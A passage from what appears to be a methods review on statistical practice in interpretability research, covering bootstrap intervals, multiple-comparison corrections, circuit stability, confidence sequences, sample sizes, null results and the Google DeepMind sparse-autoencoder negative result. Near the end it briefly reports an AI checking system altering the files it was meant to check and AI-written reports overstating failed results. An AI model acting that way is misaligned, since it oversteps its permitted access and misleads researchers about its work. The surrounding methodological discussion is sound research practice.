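The team calculated two intervals for each result, one with Wilson's formula, which treats all 1.62 million trials as independent, and one with a bootstrap. The bootstrap draws ten of the gate heads' positions at random, allowing repeats, keeps all trials for each position drawn, and recalculates the rate. It repeats the whole process 10,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the rates.

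| Model | Named the router heads' position | Wilson interval | Bootstrap over positions | Named the gate heads' position (bootstrap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.0% | 37.9–38.1 | 32.3–42.6 | 2.9% (2.2–3.7) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 37.7–37.9 | 35.4–39.4 | 3.2% (1.5–5.8) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1% | 40.0–40.1 | 31.0–47.4 | 4.9% (1.2–10.3) |

For Gemma, the bootstrap interval is about as wide as a simple interval from 140 independent trials. The 1.62 million trials are combinations of 100 concepts, 30 sets of words, 90 pairs of positions and six ways of labelling the positions, so they contain far less information than the same number of independent trials would. The main conclusion still holds, because the router heads' position is far ahead whichever way the interval is calculated.

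Zou and colleagues describe the bootstrap as deliberately conservative, but its interval may still be too narrow. It resamples only the gate heads' positions, although the claim is mainly about the router heads' positions, and it holds the concepts and words fixed. It also has only ten units to resample, about the number at which resampling fell short in Qiu's test. The right interval depends on how far the researchers want to generalise. If the claim is only about these ten positions, the study included all of them and they don't need resampling.

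On only 180 prompts with no added concept, LLaMA-3.1-8B wrongly reported a change 37.2% of the time (confidence interval 30.5% to 44.5%). The rate was 3% when the position labels were letters in alphabetical order and 87% when they were shuffled digits. If we treat the six labelling schemes as the sample, the interval widens to about 1% to 74%. This interval is only a rough guide because the team chose the schemes deliberately, but it shows that we can predict little about a seventh scheme from the average.

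### Searching through many components

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Suppose researchers ablate each one and count an effect as significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. If no head has any effect, they should expect 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 false positives. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.9%. The dead salmon study demonstrated the same problem in brain imaging, where tests without correction for multiple comparisons showed apparent brain activity in a dead fish.

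The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each head must then pass at 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035, which requires an effect of 3.58 standard errors instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but makes the intervals 1.8 times as wide. When researchers want a list of candidates to investigate further, they can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the heads they select. This less strict method finds more of the heads that matter.

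Researchers can also search on one set of prompts and test the selected heads on another. If they test only five heads on the new prompts, they need to correct for only five tests. Zou and colleagues used three sets. They selected gate heads on the first, used the second to choose how many to keep (32 per model), and measured the effects on the third. They also compared the selected heads with random sets from the same layers. But they had already limited the study to the 300 concepts that each model located best, so their results apply to concepts of that kind.

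The split has to keep each group of related items on one side. In a first analysis, Qiu split the maths templates separately within each difficulty level. The easier and harder templates came from the same original questions, so about 30 questions ended up on both sides. Splitting by original question fixed this. Similarly, a test set of new prompts from old templates can't show whether a head matters for new templates.

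### Why significant effects tend to be too large

If researchers report only significant effects, the reported effects will be too large on average. In the 20-prompt experiment, the standard error is 15 points, so an effect has to reach 29.4 points to count as significant. If the true effect is 15 points, every significant result in the right direction is at least 1.96 times the true effect.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, turned this into a procedure:

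1. Choose a plausible true effect from evidence outside the study.
2. Take the standard error from the study or its design.
3. Work out what would happen if researchers repeated the study many times.
4. Among the significant results, calculate how often the sign is wrong and how much too large the effect is on average. They call the second quantity the *exaggeration ratio*.

They also calculate *power*, the probability of a significant result. When the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, power is 80% and the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. When it is one standard error, as in the 20-prompt example, power falls to 17% and the ratio rises to about 2.5, so the average significant result would be around 37 points instead of the true 15. With 200 prompts per edit, the test would have nearly 90% power to detect the same effect and would exaggerate it little.

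Gelman and Carlin's example shows that a large sample doesn't always help. A study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. The standard error was 3.3 points, while earlier research on births suggested a true difference well under 1 point. Gelman and Carlin calculate that even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result would be about eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

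Searching many heads for the largest effect makes the exaggeration worse. If none of 144 heads has a real effect, the largest measured effect will still typically be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The prompts used to find the best-looking head therefore give a poor estimate of its true effect, and papers should report its effect on new prompts.

### How much discovered circuits vary

Automated circuit discovery combines these problems, because it estimates thousands of effects and keeps the largest. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuits change when the data change. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: identifying the indirect object, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and naming a year later than a given one.

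They resampled the prompts 100 times, with repeats allowed, and reran the whole search each time. They compared every pair of circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561, a score at which two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections.

Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, prompt by prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With the fast approximations that most searches rely on, it often exceeded the average. The average can still be reliable if there are enough prompts. With 100 independent prompts and the exact method, a standard deviation of half the average would give a standard error of about 5% of the effect. But a search must include or exclude each connection, so a small error can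 reverse the decision for any connection near the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core of connections could exist even if the others vary between searches.

The most striking figures come from changing the search settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model. On the indirect object task, one circuit's Jaccard index with the most typical circuit was 0.071. But the two circuits had only nine and six connections, with one in common. Each also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of the prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about the stability of circuits that work. The results for the task about years are more worrying, because two circuits that each gave a different answer from the full model on only about 20% of prompts had an index of 0.086.

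Part of the instability comes from the search method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher changed how the approximation follows each activation as the input shifts from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. On repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits found this way overlapped with one another at least as much as those from the standard method, and often more. In one model and task, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that discovered circuits were more stable than random ones. Across many reasonable choices of method, they scored 0.27 on its measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

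Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, though they describe this threshold as tentative. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their connections. Features from sparse autoencoders need a similar check because, according to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder with another seed.

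### Intervals that stay valid when researchers keep checking

Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop collecting data once the effect seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow for this, because each check is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. If researchers test after each of five equal batches and stop at the first significant result, the false positive rate is about 14% instead of 5%.

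Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies *confidence sequences* to this problem. These are series of intervals, one after each trial, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. Researchers can therefore stop whenever they like. The procedure is as follows:

1. State which prompts and interventions the claim covers, and choose a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the normal behaviour that a patch restores.
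2. Draw prompts and interventions at random from that population.
3. After each trial, update the average and its interval.
4. Stop when the lower limit passes a threshold chosen in advance, or when the budget runs out.

The simplest version divides the permitted error δ, here 0.05, among all possible stopping points. After n trials it uses

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

average ± √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

The δₙ add up to δ however long the experiment runs. After 100 trials, the interval is the average ± 0.26. If the researchers had fixed the number of trials in advance, the corresponding formula would give ± 0.14. The first interval is wider because it allows them to check the results at any time.

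A second version is usually much narrower. For each possible true average m, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that m is wrong. Each score B multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + λ(B − m), where the stake λ is chosen using only earlier scores. If m is the true average, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the interval contains every m for which the capital has not reached 20. When scores vary little, the capital grows quickly for wrong values of m, which narrows the interval.

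Asiaee tested both versions on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Patching 13 of its heads restored an average of 97.2% of the behaviour. The betting method needed 102 trials to establish that the true average was at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method. To establish that it was at least 95%, the betting method needed 357 trials, while the simpler method had not succeeded after 2,000. When researchers compare many components, Asiaee recommends dividing the permitted error among them, as in the Bonferroni correction.

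Researchers may also want to run more trials of interventions that seem likely to fail, which would make a plain average too pessimistic. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result. If a kind of intervention makes up 10% of the stated population but 30% of the trials, each of its results has a weight of one third. Concentrating trials this way helps to find failures but can slow confirmation. In one test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, it raised the number of trials from 64 to 131.

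The guarantee covers only the stated population and score. In the digit network, one simplified version agreed with the original on 98.4% of trials when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. In the GPT-2 test, Asiaee counts any recovery above 100% as exactly 100%, which hides the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found in this circuit. The method also requires prompts to be independent draws, so 102 prompts from a few templates would not support a claim about new templates.

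### Choosing a sample size

Researchers should choose a sample large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter for the claim. Suppose one mechanism implies that an ablation will change 55% of answers, and a rival implies that it will change no more than the 40% changed by the control edit. The sample then has to be large enough to detect a difference of 15 percentage points.

As Gelman and Carlin's figures show, 80% power requires the effect to be 2.8 standard errors. The standard error must therefore be at most 15 / 2.8, or 5.4 points. For an effect Δ and separate prompts for each edit, this gives

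prompts per edit = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / Δ²

With rates of 55% and 40%, the required sample size per condition is 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170. The number rises if the effect is smaller, the prompts share templates or the researchers search through many attention heads.

| Design | Prompts per edit |
|---|---|
| 15-point effect, independent prompts | 170 |
| 7.5-point effect, independent prompts | 680 |
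| 15 points, 2 prompts per template, ρ = 0.3 | 220, from 110 templates |
| 15 points, 10 prompts per template, ρ = 0.3 | 630, from 63 templates |
| 15 points, 144 heads with Bonferroni correction | 420 |

With a correlation of 0.3, no design with 51 templates or fewer can reach an effective sample of 170, so writing more templates is usually better than filling the existing ones with more names. Researchers can use a pilot study to estimate the correlation, but they should not base the planned effect size on it. If they planned for the 30-point effect seen in the 20-prompt experiment, they would use about 39 prompts per edit, which would give a power of only about 27% if the true effect were 15 points.

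Power of 80% refers to detecting *any* difference from zero, so a result can pass that test even if the effect is too small to matter. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, argues that their measures do not help researchers design studies properly. It recommends testing against a minimum effect instead. To pass such a test in the example, the whole interval would have to lie above 15 points.

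The number of prompts this stricter test needs depends on the gap between the true effect and the minimum. If the true effect is 30 points, the gap is 15 points, and about 160 prompts per edit are enough for 80% power. If the true effect is 20 points, the gap is only 5 points, and the test needs about 1,500 prompts per edit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* reports the same pattern for claims about the size of a circuit, where the number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best set of heads and the threshold. When a claim is this close to its threshold, researchers may do better to report the interval than to collect enough data for a yes-or-no verdict.

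## Reading null results and failed hypotheses

A test gives a null result when it does not detect the predicted effect. Suppose researchers ablate an attention head on 30 prompts and the model's answer never changes. The head may play no part in the behaviour. But the ablation may have gone wrong, another head may have taken over its role, or 30 prompts may be too few to reveal a rare effect.

### Four kinds of null result

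| What happened | How to check | What researchers may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention did not work | Try the same method where an effect is known to exist | Nothing about the mechanism |
| The study was too small | See whether the interval includes both zero and effects large enough to matter | The question is still open |
| The effect is too small to matter | See whether the whole interval lies within limits chosen in advance | The effect is negligible for this intervention on these prompts |
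| A firm prediction failed | See whether the whole interval lies outside the predicted range | The hypothesis is false, or an assumption behind the test is |

To check an intervention, researchers should confirm that it changed the activation by the intended amount. They also need a *positive control*, a case where the method should have an effect. For example, to test ablation code on GPT-2 small, they could remove the name mover heads together with their backups. This should clearly lower the logit difference on indirect object prompts. If it doesn't, the code probably has a bug.

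An edit can work as intended and still fail to reveal a real cause. Backup heads may take over, or, as in Eftekharizadeh's experiments, attention heads may still copy the cue from the prompt. In such cases, the lack of an effect means only that the causal role has not been established.

The 30 prompts with no change also leave room for a real effect. If the ablation changes the answer on a share r of all prompts, the probability of seeing no change in 30 independent prompts is

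(1 − r)³⁰

If the true rate of change is r, the probability of seeing no changes in 30 prompts is (1 − r)^30. This is 5% when r is 9.5%, so the true rate could still be about 9.5%. (Wilson's two-sided 95% interval goes up to 11.4%.) The upper limit is approximately 3/n, or 10% for 30 prompts. To bring it below 1%, researchers would need 299 prompts with no changes.

A failed prediction is more informative than a null result, provided the prediction was made in advance. Suppose a hypothesis implies that at least 60% of outputs will follow an inserted position, and only 40 of 200 do. The 95% Wilson interval is 15% to 26%, far below the prediction. More data would not save the hypothesis, even though the patch clearly has some effect.

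One study can contain both an open question and a failed prediction. *Not One Belief* (2026) examines what happens to a model's confidence when a user tries to persuade it of something false. It predicted that the model's stated confidence would rise, but stated confidence fell by 0.17. It also predicted that a probe would be better than stated confidence at telling which answers were correct after the persuasion. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. Both results missed the targets set in advance, but only the first went in the wrong direction, so the probe may still have a small advantage.

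### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Before claiming that an effect is negligible, researchers must decide how large it would have to be to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends choosing and justifying this *smallest effect size of interest* before seeing the data. Researchers can then use an *equivalence test* to check whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction.

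Suppose an ablation changes 41% of answers and a matched control changes 40%, and the researchers have decided that differences under 5 points don't matter. They test whether the true difference is above −5 and, separately, whether it is below +5. Each test allows a 5% error rate, so the result passes both exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5.

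| Prompts per edit | 90% interval, in points | 95% interval, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −7.1 to 9.1 | −8.6 to 10.6 | Undecided |
| 2,000 | −1.6 to 3.6 | −2.0 to 4.0 | Negligible |
| 20,000 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.04 to 1.96 | Negligible, though not zero |

An ordinary test against zero would give the opposite impression. It finds no significant effect with 200 prompts, where a 9-point difference is still possible, and a significant effect with 20,000, where the difference is certainly too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials and faces exactly this problem. Its solution is to report the tightest limits that the data support:

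tightest limit = |estimate| + 1.645 × standard error

With 200 prompts, the standard error is 4.9 points, so the limit is 1 + 8.1 = 9.1 points. Readers can compare this limit with whatever effect they care about. But researchers who choose the limit after seeing the data can always find one that passes, so *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such limits "exclusion bounds" and does not claim equivalence. One of its effects is −0.088 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.190 to 0.012. The interval includes zero, but the data exclude only effects of 0.174 or more in magnitude. In a replication on another model, the limit was 0.427, which is too wide to be useful, and the paper calls that result inconclusive.

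Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the limit set for the difference between them. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares routing designs for language models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks. With a limit of 0.02 on the difference in prediction loss, five of ten pairs of designs counted as equivalent. With 0.03, all ten did. As a positive control, the paper includes a different type of router, which differed from the best of the other designs by 0.033 (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041), so the test can detect a difference of that size. At the paper's loosest limit, 0.05, even this router would have counted as equivalent, so passing at 0.05 is weak evidence that two designs perform equally well.

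### What failed hypotheses do for the survivor

Researchers often test several explanations and keep the one that survives. How much the failures help it depends on what else could be true.

Suppose researchers are weighing the three accounts of how a model retrieves a name from a list. They start out 30% confident that it uses position alone, 30% that it uses the word in the question, and 20% that it uses a pointer to the answer, which leaves 20% for "none of these". Each hypothesis has its own test, which a true hypothesis fails 10% of the time and a false one fails 90% of the time. Errors in one test are independent of errors in the others.

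The position and word hypotheses both fail. The researchers then apply Bayes' rule. They multiply each explanation's starting probability by the probability of seeing both failures if that explanation were true, then divide each result by the sum of all the results.

| Option | Start | After position and word fail | After pointer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, or 7% | 0.027 × 0.1 = 0.0027, or 2% |
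| Word | 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.027, or 7% | 0.027 × 0.1 = 0.0027, or 2% |
| Pointer | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162, or 43% | 0.162 × 0.9 = 0.1458, or 87% |
| None of these | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162, or 43% | 0.162 × 0.1 = 0.0162, or 10% |
| Total | 1 | 0.378 | 0.1674 |

After two rivals have failed, the pointer hypothesis is the most likely of the named options, but it is still more likely to be false than true. The failures raise the probability of "none of these" by the same factor as that of the pointer hypothesis. Even perfect tests of the two rivals would leave the pointer hypothesis at 50%. Only its own test can separate it from explanations that nobody has thought of. Passing that test raises its probability to 87%, while failing would have lowered it to 8% and left "none of these" at 69%.

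The failed hypotheses are still useful. Without tests of its rivals, the pointer hypothesis would have reached only 69%, even after passing its own test.

Sometimes no single candidate mechanism explains a model's behavior. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a mixture of all three mechanisms, and in Enouen and Galhotra's tests up to 43% of outputs fitted none of them. It would have been wrong to conclude that one mechanism explained everything because neither of the others did.

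The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent. Tests of rival hypotheses often share a layer, a score and a piece of code, and a fault in any of these can make them all fail. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fault that makes every test fail, whether or not its hypothesis is true. After two failures, the probability of such a fault rises to 40%, and the probability of the pointer hypothesis reaches only 34%. A positive control can rule out the shared fault.

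The third hypothesis also gains little support from a test that its rivals would have passed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation system whose internals are equally consistent with representing gender directly and with inferring it from a person's profession.

### Which assumption failed

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine observed that a hypothesis cannot yield a prediction without *auxiliary assumptions*. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the *Duhem–Quine problem*.

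A test of retrieval by position might patch the final token's activation at layer 18 and predict a change in the logit difference. This prediction assumes that the positional signal has reached the final token by layer 18, that the model has not yet used it, that the logit difference would register a change, and that no backup mechanism restores the old answer. These assumptions can easily be wrong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a patch at one layer could not make the model output "cod", but a patch at the next layer could.

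A failed prediction counts more against a hypothesis when the researchers have checked their other assumptions, such as those about the layer and the score, before the main test. Suppose the hypothesis has a 60% chance of being true and the auxiliary assumption 90%, independently, and the prediction comes true exactly when both are true. The probability of failure is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. The probability that the hypothesis is true but the assumption is false is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. After a failure, the hypothesis therefore has a 0.06 / 0.46, or 13%, chance of being true. If the assumption had only a 50% chance of being true, the hypothesis would still have a 43% chance after a failure.

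After a failure, researchers may reasonably revise an assumption if they have separate evidence against it. For example, a positive control might show that no patch at layer 18 changes any answer. The researchers should then use the revised assumption to make a new prediction that could fail, and test it on prompts they have not used. They should also apply the revision to earlier successes, because if layer 18 is unsuitable, favourable results from that layer are suspect too.

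One common way to rescue a failed hypothesis is to try 32 layers and report the one that works, which risks the same false positives as an uncorrected search through attention heads. Another is to weaken the claim after the fact, from "the model uses position" to "position has some influence". The weaker claim may well be true, but it is a new hypothesis and needs its own test.

Setting numerical thresholds in advance makes both kinds of rescue visible. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which analyses a two-layer model and Pythia-70m, reports that three of its most useful results came from clearly missing such thresholds. One case exposed a wrong auxiliary assumption, that attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, would track the measured effects. Late in training, its estimates were *negatively* correlated with those effects.

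### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against, so they tested whether SAEs help with a practical task.

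The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The team reasoned that if latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe restricted to a few of them should capture the important concepts without fitting accidental patterns in the training data. It should then work better on unfamiliar prompts than a *dense* linear probe, which can use every number in the activation.

The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts, used 1,014 similar ones for validation, and tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wording designed to get a model to comply. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that asked how many words a harmful request contained. The test prompts used jailbreaks and disguises absent from training.

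The dense probe scored 1.0 on both sets of familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes with a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with more latents (about 20, in the team's summary) did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of the prediction.

The team then examined several auxiliary assumptions. They suspected that the autoencoders had seen too little chat, but further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. They also trained dense probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original activations, and 0.039 lower after the autoencoder's extra training. The autoencoder was therefore losing information that the task required.

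This is a failed prediction with a good positive control, since the dense probe shows that the information was in the activations. But the design put the autoencoders at a disadvantage in two ways. The dense probe scored 0.999, so no other method could do noticeably better and the predicted win was hardly possible. The team had also used autoencoders to clean the data. They found from one latent that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and removing that difference probably helped the dense probe too.

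Smith and colleagues list four possible reasons for the failure:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would fail.
- The autoencoders may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the autoencoder.
- Latents may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, so a probe with few latents has no reason to prefer the meaningful ones.

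The team suspects a mixture of these reasons. Distorted or missing concepts would call for better training, whereas the first reason would be a problem for the whole approach. The team gave research on autoencoders a lower priority, citing this experiment, other groups' negative results on probing, steering and *unlearning* (removing knowledge from a model), and the small number of convincing successes.

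### Replies and later work

The researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not test the central claims about autoencoders. He argued that even if latents matched human concepts perfectly, a probe restricted to a few of them might not work better on new data. In his view, the failed hypothesis was a general one, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people choose the probe's latents based on their understanding of them. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that such a large gap still counts against autoencoders, whatever its cause.

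Both can be right because they address different claims. The experiment is good evidence that these autoencoders were a poor choice for detecting a known concept with labelled data, but much weaker evidence about whether latents match anything the model uses. A success would also have been ambiguous, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders do almost as well as fully trained ones at finding a predictive latent.

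Other groups tested the practical claim more widely. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets and found that simple baselines could match autoencoders, even at spotting accidental patterns in data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call these results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones. Newer designs have done little to change this result. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that its autoencoders beat older ones on another benchmark, but only marginally on the same 113 datasets.

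*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested which part of the method fails. Using artificial data with known concepts, the team replaced the encoder, which estimates how much of each direction an activation contains, with a slower procedure that solves for these amounts separately for each input. This did not close the gap. When they also supplied the true directions, recovery was almost perfect, even for new combinations of concepts, so the part that failed was the learned directions.

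This is a good way to deal with a Duhem–Quine problem, because it replaces one suspect part at a time with a version known to work. It supports the explanations based on distorted or missing concepts, but it can't test whether harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts, because the artificial data had that structure by design.

The negative result for steering depended partly on how researchers chose the latents. An earlier benchmark had found that simple methods beat autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and name latents, and tuned the strength for each one. Steering then worked almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning, though prompting the model still worked better. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that verdicts across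 the field similarly vary with the task, the baseline and the information each method receives.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concluded that the prediction about unfamiliar data "by and large seems to have been false". This negative result narrowed the claim for autoencoders, which the team still considers useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team also released a new collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the release as a response to a surge of studies using such tools.

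### Reporting every hypothesis

Kantamneni and colleagues noted that surprisingly few negative results on autoencoders in practical tasks had appeared before their paper. Unpublished failures distort the evidence for the published results, because readers who see only the hypothesis that passed can't correct for the number of tests.

The simplest remedy is to list every hypothesis with its outcome. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports all ten of its hypotheses, of which six failed, two succeeded, one partly succeeded and one has not yet been tested. The team recorded them internally before scoring the data, and bases its credibility on reporting them all. Because the record was internal, outsiders have to trust that the list was complete.

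*Preregistration* means recording hypotheses and planned analyses in a dated document before the results are known. For a study of a mechanism, the document should specify the prompts, layers, score, controls and stopping rule, as well as what would count as a null result. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) set its margin for a null verdict at 0.05 before computing any of the quantities involved. The team published each later change to the analysis as a dated amendment before recalculating the result.

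A plan can also state how likely the study is to settle the question. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) predicted that one comparison would be inconclusive, because its power was 52% under one assumption about the effect and zero under another. The comparison gave a clear answer, a reminder that power calculations are only as reliable as the effect they assume. *Same behavior, different mechanism* suggests using a pilot study to predict how many interventions a claim will need, then registering the claim with that number, as researchers do for clinical trials.

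Researchers rarely plan every analysis in advance. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), on automated explanations of neurons, set out the wording for three possible outcomes before expanding from 40 neurons to 400. It also lists the analyses the team thought of later, including one of an overlap between training and test data that they found by accident. Readers can treat the planned analyses as tests and the later ones as leads to follow up.

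### Blind predictions on new models

Bugaud's Predict–Intervene–Validate proposal applies this discipline to whole models. In the first stage, researchers derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism and register it and its threshold before generating any test data. They check the prediction on models they have not examined. In the second stage, they alter the supposed mechanism at several strengths, with controls. In the third, they test whether the claim still holds under new conditions, without adjusting any settings.

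Bugaud tested 15 candidate hypotheses about small recurrent networks against registered thresholds, and 13 failed. The proposed mechanism involved internal dimensions that do not vary with the input. The blind prediction scored 0.97 out of 1 on 300 new networks. At the registered threshold, 97.8% of the networks it picked out were correct, and it found 92.0% of those it should have. Altering the mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

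A perfect record calls for the same caution as 0 effects in 30 trials. If the 160 tests were independent, the true failure rate could still be 1.9%. A larger obstacle is that training 300 large language models takes far more compute than training 300 small networks, so researchers would have to use a few model families, or small models trained with different random seeds.

Blind prediction also can't replace intervention. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 models to judge whether strings of brackets are balanced. Internal structures predicted which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar strings, even when the model did not rely on those structures to apply it. The paper suggests that these structures may be left over from earlier in training. A correct prediction is thus evidence of association, and the second stage of Bugaud's procedure tests whether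 the association is causal.

### Re-running the code

All of these safeguards assume that the experiment did what the paper describes. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues built an AI system that checks this by reading a study's code, running it and trying to reproduce the results. They tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were AI agents' replications of known findings, ten were AI agents' answers to open questions, and ten were code repositories written by people.

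More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the claims, plan and evidence were consistent. Human experts found 87 failures. The system found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgements, but versions that could not run the code agreed on only about 45%.

Several of the failures involve evidence that should have led to a null result. One AI-written report concluded that its results "strongly" supported a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. In another, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. A third reported a correlation of 0.66, but a re-run gave 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't disclose. The re-run was more favourable,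 but the same undisclosed choice could just as easily have hidden a failure.

The 90% figure does not mean that 90% of the findings were false, because many failures came from missing packages or incompatible software, and one check penalised repetitive code. A project also failed a check if it failed in any one of three runs. Only one expert reviewed each project, and the experts were members of the team. The system sometimes changed the files it was meant to check, until the team restricted its access. Above all, re-running code can show that a number is reproducible, but not that the experiment had the right control.

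### Exploration without a registered plan

Researchers can't register a hypothesis they don't yet have, and much of interpretability research is looking for one. A typical example is the discovery of the latent that revealed the question marks in DeepMind's data. A strict plan can also commit researchers to a layer or score that a day of exploration would have shown to be unsuitable, and they would then learn little about the mechanism from a failure. In *Not One Belief*, both registered hypotheses failed, and the team then pursued an unplanned observation that different measures of confidence responded to different parts of the user's message.

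Google DeepMind recommends a period of free exploration, limited to about two weeks, followed by an objective task that tests what the researchers think they have learned. The task can be a prediction that might fail, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The time limit keeps researchers from pursuing an attractive idea indefinitely.

This is a good argument against requiring registration for every experiment, but it doesn't justify presenting an exploratory result as a test. Researchers can explore freely, then fix the hypothesis, layer and score, and register only the final test on new prompts. This compromise takes less effort in interpretability than in most sciences. Interpretability researchers can usually write new prompts and run the same model again within hours, while psychologists who explore data from one set of volunteers have to recruit another to test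 what they found.
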